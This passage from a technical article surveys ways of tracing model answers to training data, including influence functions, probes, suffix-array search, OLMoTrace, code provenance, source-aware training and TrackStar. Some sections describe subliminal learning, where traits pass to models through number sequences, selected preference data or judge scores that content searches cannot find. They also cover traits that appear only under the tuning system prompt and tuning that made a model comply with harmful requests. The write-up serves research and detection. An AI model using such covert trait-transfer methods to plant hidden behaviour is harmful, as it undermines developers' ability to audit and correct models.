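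A tuning example that matches an answer may also be a symptom of a problem earlier in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's tuning data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But a reward signal in earlier training had favored such language. The models then used it more often, and some of their outputs became tuning data for later training. If OpenAI had deleted only the examples, the reward would have kept producing more, so it removed both. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

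### When removing the suspects changes nothing

Retraining without the suspected examples often fails to confirm that they caused the behavior. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an attempt to remove behaviors from OLMo models by deleting the tuning examples that seemed responsible. The researchers chose the examples with judge models, influence methods such as EK-FAC, and probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. For most behaviors, no method did better than deleting examples at random.

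One of the behaviors was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". After the researchers deleted the 10% of the data chosen by the attribution methods, the model said the phrase just as often, probably because a model can learn an assistant's general manner from many kinds of example. In the same experiment, training on a narrow subset of the data reproduced most of these behaviors.

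The methods work better when a behavior has a narrower source. They succeeded when the researchers deliberately mixed harmful examples into harmless data, where a judge model performed best and a probe came second. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined a problem that arose unintentionally. During preference tuning, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe to find the responsible examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the problem. *Concept Influence* finds that probes perform about as well as influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

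Developers can use the same scores before tuning to choose which examples to include. The best-known method, LESS (2024), starts with a few examples of the desired skill. It then picks the candidate tuning examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the starting examples, after adjusting for how the Adam optimizer scales each parameter's step. The selection can be useful even if some scores are wrong, because the developer needs only a good set overall. Tracing one answer depends much more on the few highest-scoring examples being right.

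### Different methods name different examples

Those top examples depend heavily on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. Gradient methods compare how examples would change the parameters, internal-state methods compare the model's activity as it processes them, embedding methods use a separate model to compare meanings, and word-overlap methods count shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tuned seven base models on each of five tasks, for 35 tuned models in total, and scored 1,000 random documents for each.

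The average rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, so a document's rank under one was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other.

They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Methods compared | Accuracy in predicting the higher-ranked document |
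|---|---|
| Same family | The only pairs consistently above 75% |
| Word overlap and embeddings | Above 65% |
| All other pairs from different families | 65% or less |

Even methods from the same family can give different results. On a general instruction-tuning dataset, accuracy between LESS's gradient method and one that corrects for curvature was only 56%.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree about pairs of documents while disagreeing about the full ranking. But their prediction rule can learn to reverse a method's order, so an accuracy of 75% means either that two rankings put about 75% of pairs in the same order or that they put about 75% in opposite orders. The paper reports high accuracy but negligible correlation between simple gradient methods and the curvature-corrected one, probably because the two rankings are similar for some test examples and roughly reversed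 for others, which cancels out in the average. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the methods agree about the documents behind a single answer.

The families also make different mistakes. When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the top-ranked examples, they found that word overlap often matched standard phrases that many prompts share. The other methods sometimes grouped examples about knowledge cutoff dates with refusals of unsafe requests, perhaps because both kinds of example teach the model a fixed reply. With one of those methods, Ai2 might have had to read through refusals to find the August 2023 date.

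The experiment doesn't show which family is right, since nobody retrained the models without the top-ranked examples. It also used random documents, most of which probably had little effect on any given answer, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, the top examples from a single method are best treated as candidates to test by retraining. Making a shortlist with a low-compute method from one family and then ranking it with a high-compute method from another is also risky, because the shortlist may leave out the examples that the second method would have ranked first.

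### Deciding between tuning and pretraining

The most direct test is to ask the model the same questions before and after tuning, using several prompts and samples as Gekhman and colleagues did.

| Before tuning | After tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Makes the claim | Pretraining is enough to explain it. |
| Doesn't make the claim | Makes the claim | Tuning taught the claim or made it easier to recall. |
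| Makes the claim | Doesn't make the claim | Tuning damaged or suppressed it. |
| Doesn't make the claim | Doesn't make the claim | The model never learned it, or the prompts fail to bring it out. |

The second row is ambiguous because a model can encode a fact without reliably including it in its answers. If even a few random samples from the untuned model contain the claim, tuning probably didn't introduce it.

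When a developer saves the model after each stage of tuning, the comparison can also show which stage was responsible. Sun, Conmy and Engels did this for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. The model's safety-related values became stronger during tuning on example conversations and weaker during preference tuning. They predicted much of the change during preference tuning from the preference data, without training on it, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* similarly found that preference tuning on the roughly 260,000 pairs used for OLMo models improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

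If the answer seems to come from pretraining, the ordinary influence formula has a problem, because it assumes a single round of training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extend it to two. They treat tuning as if it had included a penalty, with strength α, for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Apart from constant factors, the influence of a pretraining document *z* is then

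$$g_{\text{answer}}^{\top}\,(H_{\text{tune}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pre}}^{-1}\,g_z$$

From right to left, $g_z$ is the document's gradient in the pretrained model, and $H_{\text{pre}}^{-1}$ converts it into the change in the pretrained parameters if the document were missing. The next factor gives the resulting change in the tuned parameters, and $g_{\text{answer}}$ converts that into a change in the loss on the answer. With one parameter, a tuning curvature of 3 and an α of 1, the tuned parameter moves a quarter as far as the pretrained one. Pretraining documents therefore have less influence on whatever the tuning data strongly constrains.

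The penalty is a convenient assumption, since the models were tuned without it. Bao and colleagues defend it by showing that tuning changed the parameters of two models by at most 8% of the parameters' overall size.

They tested the method on a tuned model with 560 million parameters by asking it factual questions and ranking sentences that might state the answers. The two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than the one-stage formula or BM25 keyword search when the damping constant was small, but it lost most of its advantage over the one-stage formula at the largest constant they tried. Even the best results were, in their words, "far from perfect retrieval". Chang and colleagues had earlier found keyword search better than influence for locating passages that state a fact, so the formula's advantage over keyword search may not hold for other models. The test also measured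 only whether the sentences stated the facts, not whether removing them would change the answers.

For example, a larger model answered China when asked where fortune cookies originated. The highest-ranked Wikipedia article says that they are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto, Japan, made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article doesn't support the answer, though it would help a reader correct it. It may still have made "China" more likely, because it also says that Chinese restaurants in Western countries often serve the cookies.

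Bao and colleagues used embeddings to select documents from the pretraining set that were similar in meaning to the question, then used gradients to rank only those. Schoenegger and Roth's results cast doubt on this kind of shortlist, which also misses any influential document on an unrelated subject.

### Traits that content searches cannot find

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, the tuning data has no visible connection to the behavior. In the earlier example, number sequences passed on a love of cats. Researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, so neither a search for "cat" nor a search by meaning finds anything.

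Influence scores might correctly identify the number sequences as the cause, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that this would not explain how the sequences produced the behavior. The paper instead describes comparing the model's internal activity before and after tuning, which can reveal the new preference.

Questioning a tuned model can fail to reveal a trait it picked up in tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a model tuned on numbers that a wolf-loving model had produced. During tuning, its system prompt (standing instructions at the start of its input) called it ChatGPT. With the same system prompt, 98% of the tuned model's answers about animals mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, only 13% did, close to the 9% before tuning. A developer should therefore test a model under both the instructions used in tuning and those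 its users will encounter.

That paper found that the effect disappeared when all the parameters were trained, and concluded that it depends on LoRA. But the effect, though fragile, is not limited to LoRA. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) produced it without LoRA by training only the table that converts words into numbers, even in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual method.

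Traits can also pass to a model through ordinary text. Hu and colleagues scored each example in a real preference dataset by how well it agreed with a hidden instruction, and used the scores to select subsets that made models flatter users or misbehave. The traits came from the choice of examples and passed to models of different kinds. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge model can pass on a trait through its scores alone. The only text the model in training saw was its own output, so there was no text from the judge to search.

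SALVE, Hu and colleagues' method for detecting such traits, looks for instructions that would explain the tuning data as a whole. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a set of numbers in place of the system prompt until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, builds several versions sentence by sentence, and keeps those that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered instructions named the right animal, while seven standard methods for finding prompts never did. SALVE also worked on data that had failed to pass on the trait, so a developer could use it to detect a trait before tuning. But it doesn't identify the examples that carry the trait, so the developer may have to discard the whole dataset.

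## Searching pretraining data for matching text

If a model made a claim before tuning, the next place to look for its origin is the pretraining data. Scanning all of that data for every answer would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The sentence "the tower opened when the fair opened" has seven words and therefore seven suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

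| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | fair opened |
| 2 | 7 | opened |
| 3 | 3 | opened when the fair opened |
| 4 | 5 | the fair opened |
| 5 | 1 | the tower opened when the fair opened |
| 6 | 2 | tower opened when the fair opened |
| 7 | 4 | when the fair opened |

The suffix array is the list of starting positions: 6, 7, 3, 5, 1, 2, 4. The software doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can look up the words in the original text.

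Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase in neighboring rows. "Opened" begins rows 2 and 3, so it occurs twice, at positions 7 and 3. To find those rows, the software checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle row alphabetically, keeps that half of the list, and repeats the process. Searching seven rows takes at most three steps, and searching 4.6 trillion takes about 42.

The same search also finds partial matches. The phrase "the fair closed" is not in the sentence, but it would fall between rows 3 and 4. One of those two rows must contain the suffix that shares the most opening words with the phrase. Here it is row 4, which begins with "the fair". A single search therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point.

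In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for public collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. One machine with 128 processors built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Counting a phrase took under 20 milliseconds on average, without a GPU.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that stores only part of the array and reconstructs the rest when needed. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, but searching it is slower. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95% of searches with the compressed index finished within 152 milliseconds on 273 billion tokens, while the uncompressed index took 11 milliseconds on five times as much text.

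### OLMoTrace's five steps

OLMoTrace uses an infini-gram index of all the training data of the largest OLMo 2 model, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. At 7 bytes per token the index needs about 32 terabytes, and Liu and colleagues store it on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. The tool processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find the maximal matching spans. From each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word. The tool drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
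2. Keep the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlight, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with the BM25 keyword formula, using the question and answer together as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens and the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The tool keeps 23 spans for an answer of that length.

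In step 2, the tool measures a span's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. For example, a stock phrase with six tokens that each make up 1% of the data has a product of 10⁻¹². A name with three tokens that each make up a millionth of the data has a product of 10⁻¹⁸, so the tool ranks the name higher although it is half as long. Liu and colleagues first ranked spans by length. Switching to rarity raised the average relevance of the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3.

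Merging spans can mislead a reader. Suppose one training document contains "the museum opened to the public in 1962" and another, about a library, contains "to the public in 1962 after a fire". If an answer says "the museum opened to the public in 1962 after a fire", the tool could highlight the whole sentence, even though no document says this about the museum. Liu confirms that a highlighted span may not appear in full in any single document.

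### What a match is worth

In the final version of OLMoTrace, a GPT-4o judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3, and the top five an average of 1.50. About 63% of top documents scored 2 or 3. A human expert had rated an earlier version at 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five, and the judge's scores for that version correlated with the expert's at 0.73. Liu and colleagues used the judge to choose the tool's settings, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

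These scores measure only whether a document is on the right topic. Under the scoring rules, a page about the side effects of breast cancer treatment gets 2 out of 3 for a question about breast cancer symptoms. More than a third of the top documents scored below 2.

Liu and colleagues therefore warn that the documents are neither causes of the answer nor supporting evidence for it. Influence scores are needed to determine whether the matching documents are also the influential ones.

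The tool can still help with fact-checking because it often provides the web address of the original page. A reader who opens the page and judges whether it supports the claim is using the page as an outside reference. However, Liu and colleagues note that many documents appear more than ten times in the pretraining data, so ten matches may all be copies of one page.

A match is most informative when the model is unlikely to have produced the wording any other way, as with the false knowledge cutoff date. A match is less informative for OLMo's answer to a math competition problem, which included a line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line appears in the tuning data, but the formula is standard, so the model could have either memorized the line or worked out the answer.

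### Common phrases, paraphrases and translations

Short matches are common even in text that nobody copied. In the *Infini-gram* experiments, Liu and colleagues compared human-written test documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents from the collection that overlapped heavily with the test set. For a typical token in the test documents, the six tokens before it also appeared as a sequence somewhere in the collection. OLMo 2's training data is about 13 times as large, so coincidental matches in it should be longer. A match of six or seven tokens is therefore almost no evidence of where an answer came from.

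Exact search also misses many relevant passages. When Yoneda and colleagues searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for "olympics gold medalist", they found 838 exact matches. The phrase "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times, and the British spelling, "olympic gold medallist", occurs another 22,506 times.

SoftMatcha 2 finds matching text even when words are changed, added or missing. It uses embeddings of single words to find similar ones, builds variants of the query one word at a time, and discards any partial phrase that never occurs in the text. Without this pruning, the number of variants would grow much faster as the query got longer. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index and text together take up 21.6 terabytes.

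This flexibility is risky for fact-checking. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the tool rated "olympics silver medalist", which refers to a different athlete, as a closer match than "olympic gold medallist", which differs only in spelling. Anyone using such a tool to trace a claim has to read each match for changes in meaning.

Yoneda and colleagues tested how much exact search misses by looking for 2,564 questions from standard AI tests in the same web text. Exact search flagged 338. Flexible search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand. For 11 of the 29, the text contained the same problem with different details, usually numbers. The gain is small, but people often copy test questions almost word for word. Exact search would probably miss far more of the sources of an ordinary answer, since a model usually states facts in its own words.

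Flexible search still compares individual words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". It would also miss a sentence that states the same fact with a different structure. Both methods fail on translated text. If a model learned a fact from a Japanese page and states it in English, the two texts may share only a number. SoftMatcha 2 works in seven languages, but it searches only text in the same language as the query.

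### Renamed variables in code

Programmers often need to know where generated code came from, because the original code's license may require them to credit its author. A model can reproduce code but rename its variables and functions to suit the user's project. The renamed code works the same way, but each new name breaks the exact match with the original.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested whether different tools could find the original source of altered code fragments. They cut the fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and used a program to rename some of the repeated words. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so a tool that always ranks it first scores 100%, and one that always ranks it second scores 50%.

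| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 31% | 46% | 35% |
| 30 | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| 60 | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| 120 | 53% | 91% | 95% |
| 480 | 67% | 98% | 99% |

Winnowing is an older method for detecting plagiarism. It converts every run of five characters in a piece of code into a number and keeps some of these numbers as the code's fingerprints. A new variable name changes only the fingerprints near it, so the rest still match. Search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, so Gurioli and colleagues' hybrid method first uses an embedding model to find the 100 most similar pieces of code, then ranks only those by their fingerprints.

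OLMoTrace did best on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, the renamed words interrupted the matching text, so the only exact matches were short and also appeared in many other files.

The comparison is not quite fair because the program applied its renaming to all of OLMoTrace's fragments but to only about half of those given to the other two methods. This difference probably explains little of the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since the hybrid's average score fell by only 4 points when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing each eligible word from 10% to 60%.

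A bigger limitation is that every fragment had one true source in the collection, while code that a model writes may not have one. When the hybrid ranked the wrong source first, a judge model gave the result an average similarity of only 1.3 out of 5 for the shortest fragments and 2.6 for the longest, which weakens the paper's suggestion that such results may still be useful. None of the three methods was reliable for fragments of 15 tokens or fewer.

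### DataDignity's invented articles

These tools are hard to test on ordinary facts because nobody knows which document the model learned each fact from. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) solved this by inventing the facts. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then further trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and reworded versions of them. Any correct answer about the invented subjects almost certainly came from this training.

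The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omitted or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method based only on text similarity will rank a decoy about as high as the real article.

Li and colleagues asked five short questions about each article, in a plain form and in four altered forms. They counted a search as successful if the original article or a valid rewording appeared in the top ten results.

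| Form of the question | Best standard search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect wording | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The first column favors standard search because it uses the best of eleven methods for each model and form of question. The method that measured word overlap rarely succeeded, at most 0.1% of the time on the two largest models, because a short answer shares few words with a whole article.

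Adding the question to the query often made a large difference. For plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, one embedding method found the source 4% of the time from the answer alone and 33% of the time from the question and answer together. But when the question contained misleading substitute words, including it made the same method worse.

SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a method that compares the answer with the model's internal activity as it reads each document. SteerFuse needs no training, but the comparison added little except when the question's key words had been replaced. The other method, a ranker, was trained to score the true sources of example answers above decoys and other similar documents. Li and colleagues tested the ranker on articles left out of its training.

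The ranker's 52% would be hard to reproduce on a real pretraining corpus. It searched only a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas OLMo 2's data contains 3.2 billion documents. It also needed thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for ordinary pretraining data. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a source anywhere in the top ten as a success, even if a decoy ranks first.

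The test measures whether a method can find a document that supports the answer. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't prove the document caused the answer. Even when the facts were invented, the model was trained on both the original article and its rewordings, so it could have learned the answer from any of them.

### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also teach a model to cite the documents it was trained on. In source-aware training, they add an identifier to the text of each pretraining document. They then tune the model to answer questions about some of the documents and cite their identifiers, and test whether it can cite the rest.

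Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people. Whether the model could cite documents outside the tuning data depended on the position of the identifier. It could not when the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document. The model seemed to connect the identifier with the whole document rather than with the individual facts.

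Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. But repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another approach kept the single identifier but had the model quote the rest of the document before naming it. This also let the model cite new documents and harmed its general ability less, but every answer took longer to write. Both approaches needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

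The invented biographies followed fixed templates, and the method worked poorly on real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used document titles as identifiers and tested a model with 7 billion parameters on four kinds of document. They compared adding the title to each stretch of text with active indexing, which also trains the model on generated practice material. Some of this material is questions about what a named document says, and the rest is answers that combine facts from several documents and cite each one. The table shows the share of citations that were correct.

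| Documents | Title added | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

Active indexing was better on every kind of document, but at least two-thirds of its citations were still wrong. We can learn little about what GPT-4.1 knows from its scores of zero. A language model had made up titles for some of the web pages, so GPT-4.1 could not have learned those titles. Unlike the trained models, it also did not have to choose from the list of valid titles.

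A separate test on the fictional documents shows that simple repetition isn't enough. After repeated training on the same text, the model named a document from its full text 75% of the time, up from 27%, but named the source of its own answer only 6% of the time, down from 8%. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%. The model also chose the right title about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely, so it was not just guessing from the titles.

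The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original 390 million. At the same ratio, OLMo 2's training data would need around 32 trillion more tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the training to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia. A model trained this way can cite sources without retrieving anything. The retrieval system that Huang and colleagues used for comparison needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. In their tests, the model's own citations were better than the retrieval system's when retrieval was poor and worse when it was good. Combining the two generally worked best.

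These citations aren't necessarily contributive, even though the model generates them from its weights. Both papers test whether the cited document supports the answer, and neither retrains the model without that document. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, each fact belonged to only one document, so a correct citation was always to the document where the model learned the fact. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so the model could learn it from one page and cite another.

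### When the training data is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, but they can search public text instead. *Infini-gram* compared the output of Meta's Llama 2 models with a public collection because Meta had not released the models' training data. *Infini-gram mini* provides a public search of web crawls from early 2025. A match shows only that a developer could have collected the text.

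Memorized text is stronger evidence. If a model with no access to search reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. The tester has to check that the passage was not in the prompt and is not so formulaic that the model could have predicted it. Even then, the result does not identify which copy the model learned from. It could have been the publisher's page, a pirated copy or a long quotation in a review. If the model does not reproduce the passage, that proves very little, because models memorize only part of their training data.

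Correctly naming a source is weaker evidence of memorization than quoting it. GPT-4.1 got 23% of its Wikipedia citations right, but the title of a Wikipedia page is usually the name of its subject. A model that can identify the person an answer is about can guess the title without having memorized the page.

Membership tests estimate whether a document was in the training data, even when the model doesn't reproduce it. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the document, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. But models also predict clichés and standard legal wording well, even in documents they weren't trained on. More careful versions compare the loss with another model's loss on the same document, or with the same model's loss on a slightly altered copy. Many of these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which commercial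 services often don't provide.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several methods on models with public training data. In most settings, the methods barely did better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on each document only a few times, so any one document leaves a weak trace. New documents also share many phrases with old ones, as the *Infini-gram* results show, which makes it harder to distinguish text in the training data from text outside it. Some earlier successes came from comparing older training documents with newer ones from outside the training data, which a method can tell apart by detecting when the text was written.

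Most flags from a weak test are false alarms when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents were in the training data, and the test flags 30% of those and 20% of the others. It then flags 30 documents correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 14% of the flagged documents were in the training data. A flag from such a test is not enough evidence to accuse a developer of using a particular article.

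The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". Huang and colleagues, who quote this requirement, argue that such rules are a reason to develop attribution to training data. But a summary doesn't make the training text searchable. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks for the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not for a list of individual pages. A newspaper might learn from the summary that a developer collected text from its website, but not whether a particular article was included or affected an answer.

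## Estimating influence across a whole pretraining corpus

Influence scores estimate which pretraining documents made an answer more likely, whereas a text search finds only documents that match the answer. Computing the scores requires a gradient for every document in the corpus.

### The cost of a gradient for every document

Computing a document's gradient involves running the model on the document to predict each token, then calculating backward through the model's layers. Training on the document takes the same work, so scoring a corpus once takes about as much computation as one pass of training on it. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, so scoring all of C4 for that model takes roughly half as much computation as training it did.

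In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that scoring a billion tokens with a Llama model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU. At that rate, scoring OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 670,000 hours, or 76 years, on one GPU. Using a 160-million-parameter model and lower-precision arithmetic cut the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens.

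Storage is a separate problem. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so at two bytes a number, a single gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. For all of C4, the total is

$$365{,}000{,}000 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.8 \text{ million TB}$$

One solution is to compare each gradient with the questions of interest as soon as it is computed, then discard it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* did this for dozens of questions at a time. This method needs little storage, but every new batch of questions requires another pass through the documents.

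The other solution is to compress the gradients and keep them. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers:

$$365{,}000{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 48 \text{ TB}$$

Their index was 87 TB, which suggests that they stored four bytes per number. Once the index exists, a new question requires computing only one new gradient and comparing it with the stored ones. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that can either store gradients or discard them as it goes.

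The compression itself must be efficient, because a single random matrix that shortened the full gradient to 65,536 numbers would have about 500 trillion entries. TrackStar instead arranges the gradient as 16 large matrices and multiplies each on both sides by a thin random matrix, which leaves 16 grids of 64 by 64, or 65,536 numbers. Keeping more numbers would have helped little for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that size, but Chang and colleagues did not have enough computer memory to keep more.

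### What each of TrackStar's corrections removes

For a training document *z* and a question *q* paired with its answer, TrackStar computes

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{g_z}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert\, \lVert G(q) \rVert}$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient and *P* is the random projection. The other terms are corrections, and each removes a different kind of misleading result.

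Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ keeps a few parameters from dominating every comparison. $V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already tracks during training. A parameter whose gradients are usually around 100 would otherwise far outweigh one whose gradients are around 1 in a dot product, but after the division they count about equally. The division comes before the projection, which mixes the parameters together.

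The matrix *R* replaces the curvature matrix in the influence formula. TrackStar estimates *R* from the gradients and gives less weight to directions in which many documents have large gradients. This removes features common to much of the training text. TrackStar applies half of the correction to the document's gradient and half to the question's, so that the two can be processed separately.

That still left many top-ranked documents that merely resembled the wording of the questions. Questions about which country a place is in, for example, all used the phrase "is located in the following country". Chang and colleagues therefore computed a second matrix from the questions and mixed it with the first:

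$$R = \lambda R_{\text{questions}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{training}}$$

Setting λ to 0.99 for C4 reduced the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The remaining signal is more specific to the fact. Someone tracing a single answer may not have a set of similar questions for estimating the second matrix. They would then have to write some or use the unmixed version, which was less accurate.

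Finally, dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors removes the advantage of documents with large gradients, which are often long and irrelevant. Suppose the question's vector is (1, 0), a long page's is (3, 10) and a short passage's is (2, 0). The dot product is 3 for the page and 2 for the passage, so the page ranks first, although most of its gradient points in a different direction from the question's. After the division, the page scores 0.29 and the passage scores 1.

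### Supporting text and influential text

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, chosen to include rare and common ones. They presented each fact as an unfinished statement, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", paired with the correct answer. They searched all of C4 and scored the results in two ways.

They measured support by the reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact, the same measure as in the code-search test. They used an entailment model to identify such passages. When people checked 100 passages the model had accepted and 100 it had rejected, they disagreed with the model on 13% of the accepted passages and 11% of the rejected ones.

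The tail-patch test measures a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model for one more step on that passage and measuring how much the probability of the answer rises. The score is the average over the top ten passages for each question.

| Method | Average reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
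| Gecko, an embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without *R* | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without *R* or division by length | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

Keyword search (BM25) was much better than TrackStar at finding text that supports the answer, but much worse at finding text that makes the answer more probable. The result was similar in a second test on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, where BM25 scored 0.592 for support and 0.41 points for influence, and TrackStar scored 0.365 and 0.90. Training on the sentences that the dataset labels as stating each fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, so even a perfect search for supporting text would have scored lower than TrackStar on influence.

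The single-step test is biased toward gradient methods, because a dot product of gradients estimates the effect of one training step. But this bias can't explain all the results, since the method in the last row of the table is close to a plain dot product and found almost nothing influential. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections mostly remove noise.

A more serious problem is that the test measures how much a model can still learn from a passage it has already trained on twice. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from a page, the page may add little. The test therefore doesn't measure what the model would have answered without the page in the corpus, and nobody can retrain a model of this size enough times to find out.

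TrackStar does poorly at a small scale, where its scores can be checked by retraining. Quirke and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tested four methods against the results of 400 retrained models, using the linear datamodeling score. TrackStar scored 0.184, EK-FAC 0.257, SOURCE 0.387 and MAGIC 0.983. TrackStar's score may be low partly because this measure adds up the scores of all the removed examples, while TrackStar's division by length discards information about the size of each effect. Quirke and colleagues recommend the most exact method that the user has the compute to run, but the methods that beat TrackStar by the most need checkpoints saved during training and take too much compute to use on a corpus like C4.

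### What influential passages contain

To see why influential passages often fail to support an answer, Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages for each question by what each passage mentions. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names but didn't state the fact.

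Some passages state a different fact of the same kind. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top result explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage may teach the model that a place whose name includes a person's name is named after that person.

Other top results share only a name with the question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, an American professor who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have had no information about Shumye and based its answer on his Ethiopian first name.

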